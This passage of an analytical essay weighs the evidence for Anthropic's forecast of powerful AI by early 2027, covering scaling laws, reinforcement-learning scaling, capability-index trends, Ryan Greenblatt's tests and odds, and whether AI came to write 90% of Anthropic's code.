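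Agreement from another company would be stronger evidence, since its staff work with different models and data. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki gave March 2028 as an internal goal for automated AI research and said the date might be quite wrong. That is close to Clark's estimate, although it is a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has similar commercial reasons for optimism. Leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, later signed a joint statement that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The statement, which Clark reprinted in his newsletter, gives no date.

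In November 2025 Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, though it thought powerful AI more likely than not within ten years. Six months later Clark, the only colleague who had publicly repeated Amodei's date, gave odds that implied a chance of at most about 18%, which is closer to Redwood's estimate than to the forecast on Anthropic's website.

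## Weighing the reasons given: the argument from scaling

Amodei expects powerful AI soon mainly because AI systems have improved steadily for years as developers trained them with more compute. This record is a good reason to expect better models in 2027, but a much weaker reason to expect powerful AI by early 2027, because nobody has measured how much more the models must improve to qualify.

### The Big Blob of Compute

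In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a note called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he recalled in the February 2026 interview with Patel, he argued that clever new techniques matter very little and that a few other factors determine how capable an AI system becomes. He thought he had listed seven. Four are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and variety of the data, and the length of training. Another is an objective, meaning the target that training pushes the model towards, that keeps working however large the model gets, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning (RL). The other two concern numerical stability, which means keeping the numbers inside a large model from growing or shrinking so much that training fails.

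The note covered AI in general, because in 2017 language models were only one line of research among several, alongside robots and game-playing programs. Amodei told Patel that he still holds the hypothesis and has seen little that conflicts with it. Together with what he has said and written since, it gives this argument for an early date:

1. A few inputs, above all compute and data, determine how capable a model becomes.
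2. In pre-training, a model's errors fall by a predictable proportion each time developers multiply the compute.
3. In reinforcement learning, scores on tasks rise just as predictably.
4. These gains add up to general ability. In Amodei's description, the models went from a smart high-school student to a smart college student, and then began to do PhD-level and professional work, with programming further ahead.
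5. Developers can keep increasing compute for at least another year or two.
6. Powerful AI is close enough that another year or two of such gains will probably reach it.

A reader could accept everything except the last step and still expect powerful AI in 2035.

### What the scaling laws measured

The best-known evidence about pre-training comes from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Four of its ten authors, including Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. The researchers trained many models of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next.

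When compute was the limiting factor and the researchers divided it well between a larger model and more data, the loss followed a power law:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the text. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. With the constant from the paper, one petaflop-day of compute (a million billion operations a second for a day) gives a loss of 2.66, and ten petaflop-days give 2.37. The probability the model typically gives the correct next piece of text rises from about 7% to about 9%.

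That is a small gain for ten times the compute, and the next tenfold increase removes only 11% of the remaining loss. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The law is valuable because it held consistently across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend leveling off, though they knew it eventually had to, because no model can predict text perfectly.

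In June 2026 Amodei wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". The 2020 law instead describes diminishing returns on one measure, so rapid progress under it requires companies to keep multiplying their compute. Amodei also told Patel that pre-training was still producing gains, but he gave no figures, so outsiders cannot check whether the law still holds for Anthropic's largest models.

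### From lower loss to new abilities

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks, and they warned that smooth improvement could hide abrupt changes in ability. Amodei agreed in his August 2023 interview with Patel, where he compared the problem to being able to predict the average weather but not the weather on a particular day. Models sometimes learned to write code very suddenly. Their accuracy at addition also rose suddenly, but the probability they assigned to the right answer had been climbing long before that, from one in a million to one in a thousand.

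Steady gains in reliability can produce a jump in performance on long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. The definition of powerful AI includes work lasting weeks, so a small improvement in reliability could make a model suddenly useful for that work. For the same reason, a model that seems close could still fail almost every time. A forecaster can't tell from the loss curve which situation a model is in.

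By January 2026 Amodei was using "scaling laws" for a broader claim, that more compute and more training tasks make AI predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". Glenn Lockwood objects to stretching the term this way in his notes, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. He compares it to how people reinterpreted Moore's law, the rule about the growing number of transistors on a chip, so that it would still hold. Lockwood is right that the meaning has changed. The broader claim could still be true, but the 2020 paper measured only how well models predict text, so the evidence for it has to come from tests of what models can do.

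### Does reinforcement learning scale in the same way?

Patel pointed out that there was "no publicly known scaling law" for reinforcement learning (RL). Amodei told him that Anthropic was "seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". Other companies had published results in which a model's score on maths contests rose by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training time. He said Anthropic saw this pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

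This was not quite right, because researchers at Meta and several universities had published one four months earlier for a narrow set of tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour each) to train models, mostly on maths problems with checkable answers. They tested the models on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

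*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the score near the start, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, for example, the model has made 50% of the gain at *M*, 91% at ten times *M* and 99% at a hundred times *M*, so the first tenfold increase adds far more than the second. In the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

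The result supports Amodei on predictability, but it doesn't show that RL is "just the same" as pre-training, because this curve flattens at a ceiling for any one model and set of training problems. Larger models had higher ceilings, so a developer who reaches one can move to a larger model. The ceiling also depended on the method, rising from 52% to 61% when the researchers did the calculations in the model's last layer more precisely. Amodei could count that improvement as support for his hypothesis, since numerical stability was on his list. But the choice of training formula also moved the ceiling a lot, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

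*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* left open how loss relates to useful ability. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides part of the answer. Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL, and the relationship became more consistent as the amount of RL grew. This is good evidence that pre-training and RL reinforce each other, at least on the reasoning tasks in the study.

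The evidence for long-range prediction is weaker. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both fit past results almost perfectly, and the flattening usually appears only late in training, at more compute than most researchers can afford. A developer on the rising part of the curve therefore can't easily tell whether a ceiling is near. In the study, predictions up to twice the compute were highly reliable in maths but varied more in coding and planning. Doubling is a small step compared with the increase between OpenAI's models o1 and o3, which was more than tenfold in RL compute, according to Khatri and colleagues.

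*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports successful predictions over a hundredfold range of compute, but only in two test environments, one of them the game Craftax. The predictions worked much better with a chess-style rating than with the average raw score, so how regular progress looks depends partly on the measure chosen. The researchers began the study because reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, still lacked a guiding principle for predictable scaling. Their results are a start, but two environments don't cover the wide variety of tasks that Amodei described. Anthropic may have found a broader law privately, but outsiders would have to take Amodei's word for it.

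RL may also have given an unusually large boost in its first years. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From that starting point, a developer can multiply RL compute by ten while raising the total by only about a third. Another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by about three and a half, and the one after that by about eight. Once RL takes up most of the compute budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. The early gains may therefore not continue at the same pace, though progress had not visibly slowed by the middle of 2026.

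### Sutton's objection

Patel's most fundamental challenge came from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" appeared a couple of years after Amodei's note, and Amodei considers its hypothesis basically the same as his own. Yet Sutton is sceptical of large language models. Patel paraphrased his reasoning, while admitting that Sutton might put it differently. A system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. If developers have to train models in such skills, the models probably lack the core of human learning, and the companies are scaling the wrong thing.

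Amodei replied that this was a puzzle but probably didn't matter. He compared RL with the early history of pre-training. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web, could do things that nobody had trained it to do. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, roughly as a statistician would by fitting a line. Amodei thinks RL is going the same way, from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, developers don't need a practice environment for every skill, because the model generalises from a variety of them.

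He conceded that models need trillions of words to learn from, far more than people do. But a model starts from random numbers, while evolution has already given the human brain a great deal of structure, so he placed training somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning. He also pointed out that a trained model learns from its context, the text it can take in at one time. A person would need days or weeks to read a context of a million words, and the model can adapt to what is in it without further training.

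Patel asked why companies paid for so many practice environments if models could already learn this way. He said that in his own work, a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he couldn't coach it to improve over several months as he could an employee. Amodei replied that in programming, users rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company, because it can read all the existing code. Patel thought programming was a special case because the code records most of what a new programmer has to learn, and few other jobs have such a record.

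A LessWrong commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, defends the companies on practical grounds, arguing that training on more data and tasks clearly works and that learning on the fly so far does not. This explains the companies' spending, but it concedes Sutton's point that something is missing. Later evidence also favours Patel. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a July 2026 test of whether models improved by repeatedly playing a complex board game. The results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. One board game is a small sample, but it tests the disputed ability more directly than a maths contest does.

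For the forecast, the main question in this disagreement is whether a model could do weeks of independent work without learning as it goes. Amodei said existing methods "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses, but that he did not know for sure. He saw "a good chance" that within a year or two researchers would also solve continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning on the job. If powerful AI requires continual learning, its arrival depends partly on a research result that scaling curves don't predict.

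### Money, chips and power

Under a logarithmic law, the pace of improvement depends on how fast compute grows. If a company multiplies its training compute by four every year, it gets a tenfold increase every 20 months. If it only doubles it each year, a tenfold increase takes 40 months, and progress from scaling is half as fast. Without better chips or more efficient methods, two equal steps along the curve would raise the cost of a training run from one billion dollars to ten billion, and then to a hundred billion. Each step also needs factories to make the chips and power stations to run them.

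These limits matter less for early 2027 than for later years. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so companies had to arrange most of the capacity for the forecast window well in advance. Globaia reports that METR independently assessed AI research at Anthropic and saw no clear bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms over the 12 months from November 2026. METR had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, METR had inside access, and its judgement makes a sudden stop before the spring of 2027 unlikely.

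### Have the gains continued?

Tests measure a model's abilities more directly than loss curves do. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Combining tests allows comparisons over a longer period than a single test would, because models eventually get nearly everything on an older test right.

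The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to do this improved by 6 points a year. The record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, just under 15 points a year in both periods. Scores therefore show no sign of levelling off or accelerating during the time when, according to Amodei, the models were approaching powerful AI.

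Progress sped up in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it follows one smooth law. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and links it loosely to reasoning models and the greater use of RL. Amodei can fairly reply that RL was already on his 2017 list. But someone who extended the older trend would have predicted a score of about 144 for June 2026, which is about 18 points too low. A new way of using compute more than doubled the rate of progress, and the pre-training law did not predict it. Future changes could speed progress up again, or the gains from the last one could run out. The index also plots scores against time, not compute, so it can't separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

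### From a trend to a year

Epoch's trend line reaches about 170 at the start of January 2027 and, if extended, about 173 at the end of March. Dating powerful AI from this trend requires knowing what score powerful AI would have. Nobody has established that score, and the date varies by years depending on which score is chosen.

| Score assumed for powerful AI | When the current trend would reach it |
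|---|---|
| 170 | January 2027 |
| 180 | September 2027 |
| 190 | June 2028 |
| 200 | February 2029 |

Even with an agreed score, the trend would be too imprecise to pick out a six-month window. For 3 December 2026, Epoch gave a 90% prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record model, a range equal to about eight months of progress. The index may also miss some of the definition's requirements, since a model could score very well on tests and still be unable to work unsupervised for two weeks.

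Amodei fills this gap with his ladder from school to university to professional work. It conveys how much the models have improved, but its steps have no fixed size. A person who can do PhD-level research can almost always learn to run an office or edit a video too, whereas a model's abilities are much less even, as Amodei acknowledges. The ladder also doesn't measure how far models must go from beginning to do professional work to surpassing Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Amodei says that progress has matched his expectations to within "a year or two". That error is small for a forecast made in 2017, but it is two to four times as long as the window on Anthropic's website.

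The scaling evidence therefore supports continued progress through 2027, probably at something like the recent rate. Only Amodei's estimate of how far AI still has to go ties that progress to a particular year, and that estimate rests on his judgement. His other reason for an early date is recursive self-improvement. In a passage of the January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its own next generation. If so, progress could accelerate, and a date that looks too early on the current trend could be right. Without such an acceleration, the scaling record fits 2029 as well as it fits early 2027.

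## Stating the forecast so that it can be proved wrong

Anthropic published its forecast without saying what would show it to be false. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on the forecast, turned the definition of powerful AI into three tests, set a deadline, and gave his own odds of about 6%. He asked anyone who thought he had misread Anthropic to correct him.

### Three tests and a deadline

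Greenblatt asked what work an AI with the defined properties could take over from people. He inferred three things:

- **AI R&D.** AI can advance the field on its own, at least about as fast as human researchers would. People might still settle a rare question about priorities. He takes the supply of compute and data as given.
- **Remote scientific R&D.** In most relevant fields, AI can do nearly all the research work that people at a given company or laboratory could do remotely, once it has enough background. It need not do this for every company at once, because there may not be enough compute.
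- **Remote office work.** AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that don't require physical presence. Greenblatt guesses that developers could run enough copies to cover more than a quarter of such work in America, if they used their compute for that and the law allowed it.

All three tests concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Anthropic never promised to release powerful AI by the deadline, and a developer could keep it secret for a while, although Greenblatt expects strong public evidence would appear soon afterwards.

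He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of the three at the start of July 2027. He reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year, which ends in April, and allows two more months to be charitable.

Because of the word "any", the forecast could turn out neither clearly false nor fulfilled. This would happen if, by July, AI had automated AI research but couldn't run a payroll department. Greenblatt treats automated AI R&D as the minimum, because the definition plainly implies it and because employees of AI companies could judge it fairly easily. The other two would take longer to judge, since someone would first have to give the AI the knowledge each job requires, so AI R&D is the most practical test.

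He also had to put a number on Anthropic's confidence. Its wording ranged from "could", which he took to mean perhaps 25%, to "we expect". He settled on about 50%.

### A timetable made from "AI 2027"

A test that nobody can apply until July 2027 is of little use to people who have to plan before then. Greenblatt therefore worked out what the world should look like at earlier dates if powerful AI finished training at the start of March 2027. He assumed fairly smooth progress, because if AI improved in one sudden leap, the earlier dates could not be used to check the forecast.

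His starting point was "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up and then takes over AI research. He judged powerful AI to be halfway between two of its milestones, the "superhuman AI researcher" and the "superhuman remote worker". The scenario reaches that halfway point in September 2027. He thought that by October 2025 the real world had reached only the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. Anthropic's date was 17 months away. Since 17/27 is about 0.6, he shortened the rest of the scenario to about 60% of its original length. This cut the six months between a superhuman coder and powerful AI to about three and a half. He then filled in the earlier checkpoints partly by judgement, assuming that progress speeds up along the way.

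| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of task, in human working time | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5 hours, half the time | The starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day, more than half the time | People write very little code by hand and manage AIs instead |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks, more than half the time; a day or two, the vast majority of the time | AI usually succeeds at writing production-ready software to run a large model on an unfamiliar chip |
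| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months, more than half the time; a few weeks, 90% of the time | With some management, AI does the job of a junior research engineer |
| December 2026 | No figure; AI does the work itself | All or virtually all research engineering | A little earlier, AI can usually rewrite the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch |
| February 2027 | No figure | All or virtually all AI R&D | Other fields lag somewhat but improve rapidly |
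| March 2027 | No figure | Powerful AI | All three tests met |

A speed-up factor of 3 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having its research engineers think, type and talk three times as fast. Their output may rise by less than that, because they may be waiting for compute. Task length is the time a competent engineer with no special knowledge of the task would need, and the tasks are drawn at random from the company's own engineering work.

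The timetable requires very fast progress. Task length would have to double about every two months to grow from 1.5 hours to an eight-hour day in five months, then about every four weeks to grow from a day to two working weeks between March and June. Greenblatt expected it to double about every five and a half months over the next year or two. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the timetable's March 2026 row, with research engineers working about 1.75 times as fast.

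Anthropic never endorsed these checkpoints. If its leaders expected a sudden advance late in the period, their forecast could still be right even if the autumn checkpoints were missed. But anyone who rejects the checkpoints for that reason should say what they expected to see instead.

### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

Greenblatt's main reason was that known trends pointed to a later date. When he wrote, METR's record of time horizons implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time and three-hour tasks about 80% of the time. The timetable has AI doing all of a company's research engineering by then. METR's tasks are also easier to check than most real ones, and Greenblatt guessed that horizons on a company's own tasks were about half as long.

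An AI that passed METR's longest tests would still have to improve before it could fully automate engineering. METR compares AI with good software engineers, but full automation requires AI to beat the best research engineers at their hardest problems. In other fields, AI has often needed more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. Greenblatt also expects companies to need many awkward skills that most medium-sized tasks don't require. He thinks one to four years could pass between automated engineering and powerful AI. Even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he would have bet against powerful AI by early 2027.

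Greenblatt then answered four arguments that progress would be faster than the trend. One is that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do all of it. He agrees that this makes early dates more likely, but thinks the large effects come later, when AI is more capable. He estimates that making engineers effectively ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster, because research also depends on things other than engineering.

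He set out the arithmetic for a whole research staff in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from April 2026. If AI makes everyone *s* times as fast, overall progress speeds up by roughly

*P* = ⅔ × *s*^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need compute for experiments, and speeding up staff doesn't create more of it. The final third stands for progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect either. With *s* = 4, *P* is about 1.75. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put *P* between about 1.3 and 2.1. Anywhere in that range, staff would need a very large speed-up quite early for the timetable to reach its last rows.

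Another argument was that companies had not yet learned to scale reinforcement learning properly and would do so in early 2026. Greenblatt disagreed in November 2025 but left his reasons for a separate post.

A third is that the time-horizon trend will steepen. This is plausible in principle. An AI that notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working however long the job is, so beyond some level of skill each doubling should be easier than the last. Greenblatt objected to the timing. For research engineering to be fully automated by the end of 2026, the steepening had to take hold almost completely within the next two doublings, somewhere between two-hour and eight-hour tasks, and the past data gave no particular reason to expect it there.

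The last is a trend-breaking advance in automated programming, which Greenblatt thinks happens about once every ten years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the 16 months from November 2025 to March 2027 is about 12%, and many would come too late or be too small. He had already concluded in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that most ways of automating AI R&D before 2028 involved a breakthrough of this kind.

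A reader of the November post reached a similar ceiling from the METR trend alone. The trend had held for six years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance that an unbroken run continues, gives a 7/9 chance that it holds for two more. That leaves about a 22% chance of a break. If half of all breaks are upwards, the chance of a break in Anthropic's favour is 11%. Only some of those breaks would be large enough, so 6% is reasonable on this reckoning. The calculation uses no details about AI, so it is little more than a sanity check.

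Greenblatt had more sympathy for a simpler argument. Eighteen months earlier AI could barely do multi-step software work, and now it was decent at it, so perhaps in another eighteen months it would master it. He admitted that people had been using the time-horizon trend to make predictions for only a short time and that it might be misleading. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineering at AI companies more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

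### What he changed in 2026

By the following spring, Greenblatt thought he had been too cautious. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Several new models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and METR's time horizon had doubled about every three and a half months during 2025.

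Greenblatt said he had underestimated AI's time horizon on one kind of programming job. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and it now seemed to be about 20 times as long, perhaps more than 100. These are large jobs that need no new ideas and whose results a computer can check quickly and cheaply. The AI writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats this for as long as necessary, so a bad decision along the way does little damage. He estimated that by 1 March 2026 public models with suitable supporting software could do half of such jobs at lengths somewhere between a month and several years.

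This weakens two of his November replies. He now had a higher opinion of reinforcement learning, and the trend for these jobs had steepened earlier than he had expected. But most AI research is unlike these jobs, because experiments can be very expensive, and choosing and interpreting them takes judgement. He found that AI often lacked this judgement and was acquiring it more slowly than other skills.

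The discovery also shows a weakness in using task length as a checkpoint, which is that the result depends on how the tasks are chosen. On jobs chosen for being easy to check, AI had arguably passed the September 2026 row by March. Greenblatt thought AI's time horizon was two or three times shorter on tasks drawn at random from a company's work than on METR's tasks. His November wording specifies random tasks, which makes it a much better test than "AI can do months of work".

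Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* questioned whether the long jobs were really long. One argued that if a large team could finish a job in relay, with each person staying only a few hours or days, the job's true horizon is the length of one person's stay. Greenblatt agreed that this might reduce months to a few days, but said an AI with a short horizon in this sense could still speed up research a great deal. Another commenter disputed how much human work it would take to write a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt estimated about a year, while the commenter was confident only that it was more than a month. Judges in July 2027 should expect similar disagreements, since these two differed this much after both studying the finished program.

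Speed-up factors are also hard to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a survey in which its staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from the model Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt doubted that this was a fourfold speed-up as he defines it. His own low-confidence estimate was 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. The engineering figure is what he had expected for December, and nearly what the timetable required in March. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later forecast, cites his private estimate of 1.7 for AI R&D labour.

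If Greenblatt had believed the factor of four, he would have moved his median date for "AI R&D parity" from five years away to two and a half, or about October 2028. A company reaches parity when it would lose less by dismissing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. Parity is easier to reach than full automation, so by Greenblatt's reasoning, even a reader who accepted the survey at face value could still think early 2027 is too soon.

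AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", no longer supports anything as fast as the compressed timetable, if it ever did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches that milestone when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The compressed timetable puts a harder milestone, complete automation of research engineering, in December 2026.

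### Looser and stricter readings

Someone who dislikes the result in July 2027 could dispute what "powerful AI" meant, and the original texts leave room for that. Greenblatt noted that the term might cover a range of abilities, with Amodei's description near the middle or top and the forecast referring to the bottom. He rejected this reading because Anthropic attached nearly the same description to its forecast.

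He also considered a job-by-job reading, under which a model might be able to replace any one remote worker but lack the variety of viewpoints in a large organisation, so companies would still need many people. He thought this reading clashed with the phrase "country of geniuses", and he was right, since a country presumably includes people who disagree.

The phrase "hours, days, or weeks", which describes how long the tasks take, is also ambiguous. Amodei might mean tasks that would take a person a week, or tasks that would take the AI a week of uninterrupted work. At 10 to 100 times human speed, the AI would do 10 to 100 weeks of human work in that week. The forecast could therefore require a system that can finish a week-long assignment or one that can finish a two-year project.

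The table applies four readings of the forecast to several possible situations. "Intellect only" leaves out the requirement that the AI work alone. "Amodei's full text" adds to Greenblatt's tests the requirements that the AI surpass the best people at every kind of computer work and run in millions of fast copies.

| Situation on 1 July 2027 | Intellect only | Job by job | Greenblatt's three tests | Amodei's full text |
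|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves problems like a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, but people must direct any job longer than a day | True | False | False | False |
| AI has automated AI R&D at one company and lags well behind experts in most other fields | False | False | Neither met nor clearly false | False |
| AI can do any single remote job as well as the best people, but companies still need people to run their research | True | True | Met for office work only | False |
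| AI meets all three tests and equals the best people without surpassing them | True | True | True | False |
| AI meets all three tests, surpasses the best people at all computer work and runs in millions of fast copies | True | True | True | True |
| The same system arrives in October 2027 | False | False | False | False |

Greenblatt's tests are the fairest for the forecast on Anthropic's website, because that version requires AI to work autonomously but not to outperform the best people. Amodei's full text is the right standard for his own statements.

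The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by years. In his 2026 revision, Redwood Research's Greenblatt gave early 2031 as his median for AI R&D parity. His median was about three and a half years later for an AI that employers would prefer to the top human expert in any important field of research, excluding physical work. The later milestone is close to Amodei's wording.

### How much should one result change a reader's mind?

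Suppose that by July 2027 the forecast has plainly failed. Someone who gave it a 6% chance had put 94% on failure, while someone who gave it 50% had put only 50% on failure, so the evidence favours the 6% view by 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. If the forecast succeeds, the evidence favours the 50% view by 0.50/0.06, or about 8 to 1.

A reader can apply these ratios by multiplying them by their starting odds. Someone who began undecided between the two views would give 65% to Greenblatt's after a failure and 89% to Anthropic's after a success. Someone who began 80% confident in Anthropic's view would still be 68% confident in it after a failure, without any mistake in reasoning.

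The two outcomes differ so much because forecasts made at 50% should fail half the time, so failure would not surprise anyone much, while success would shock anyone who had given it a 6% chance. Greenblatt likewise warns against changing one's mind too much over this one prediction in isolation, though he adds that its proponents should admit it if the prediction fails.

How much a failure counts also depends on what Anthropic is taken to have claimed.

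| Probability Anthropic meant | If it fails, evidence for the 6% view | If it succeeds, evidence for Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| 25% ("could") | 0.94/0.75, or 1.3 to 1 | 0.25/0.06, or 4 to 1 |
| 50% (Greenblatt's reading) | 0.94/0.50, or 1.9 to 1 | 0.50/0.06, or 8 to 1 |
| 80% (a firm "expect") | 0.94/0.20, or 4.7 to 1 | 0.80/0.06, or 13 to 1 |

Anthropic can't fairly claim the bottom row's credit for a success and the top row's excuse for a failure.

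Some of this evidence was due before the deadline. Greenblatt reasoned that a company that put 50% on powerful AI by early 2027 must have put at least 25% on it arriving before October 2026, because anyone unsure of the date would give earlier months some probability too. If he put 1% on that earlier period, reaching October without powerful AI favoured his view over the company's by 0.99/0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. The remaining months can then add only about 1.4 to 1, because the two ratios multiply to the same 1.9. Anyone who updated in October and then applied the full 1.9 in July would be counting the earlier evidence twice.

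How a forecast fails can be far more informative than the fact that it failed. If AI is doing nearly all AI research by July 2027 and powerful AI follows in the autumn, Anthropic will have been wrong on its own terms but much closer to the truth than its critics. If research engineers are only twice as fast as they were without AI, the company's overall picture of progress was wrong. Greenblatt says that a 2026 matching his own expectations would "pretty dramatically falsify" Anthropic's perspective. This is consistent with his advice not to overreact, because here he is judging the path of progress, which can separate the two views much more sharply than a missed date can. As an invented example, if a year that slow had a 60% chance under his view and a 10% chance under Anthropic's, seeing it would favour his view by 6 to 1.

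This is why he wanted intermediate predictions from the company. In November 2025 he knew of only one set, Amodei's claims about how much code AI would soon write.

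## Checking the prediction that AI would write nearly all code

In March 2025, in a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. This seems to have come true about a year late for Anthropic's own codebase, but there is no good evidence that it has come true yet for code in general.

### The words and the dates

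Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked Amodei where he stood on jobs, and Amodei used programming as his example. According to the council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code".

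Three to six months from March 2025 is June to September 2025, and twelve months is March 2026. Amodei was more confident about the three-to-six-month forecast ("I think") than the twelve-month one ("we may be").

He also said that programmers would still decide what a program was for, settle its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. As long as people had to do these things, AI would make programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" as well.

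In the same conversation he said that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would come in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", and that he was 70 or 80 percent confident. That means spring 2027 to spring 2029, mostly later than the "late 2026 or early 2027" that Anthropic put on its website that month.

### "Absolutely true"

In September 2025, at the end of the six months, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In an October interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic and several of its customers "that is absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that he meant "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

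Reporters mostly repeated the first answer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* is one example.

Greenblatt examined the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using private conversations with Anthropic employees and Amodei's public statements. He counted merged lines, meaning lines added to a shared codebase that colleagues might use or the company might deploy. He excluded code that models produce during training. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, if it was the kind an employee might have written.

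By this count, Greenblatt put Claude's share at roughly 50%. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. Including single-use scripts, the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though it was hard to measure. An Anthropic employee had told a conference that the company was already at 90%, which Greenblatt thought was false.

He concluded that the prediction had failed. It bothered him more that Amodei had called it true and then partly withdrawn that claim without clearly correcting it. He advised readers not to put much trust in Amodei's unscripted remarks, and asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain how it had measured it.

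His 50% figure is an outsider's estimate, based on sources he could only partly name. It is plausible because Anthropic's later figures show the share of its code written by AI still rising towards 90% in 2026.

### The official figures

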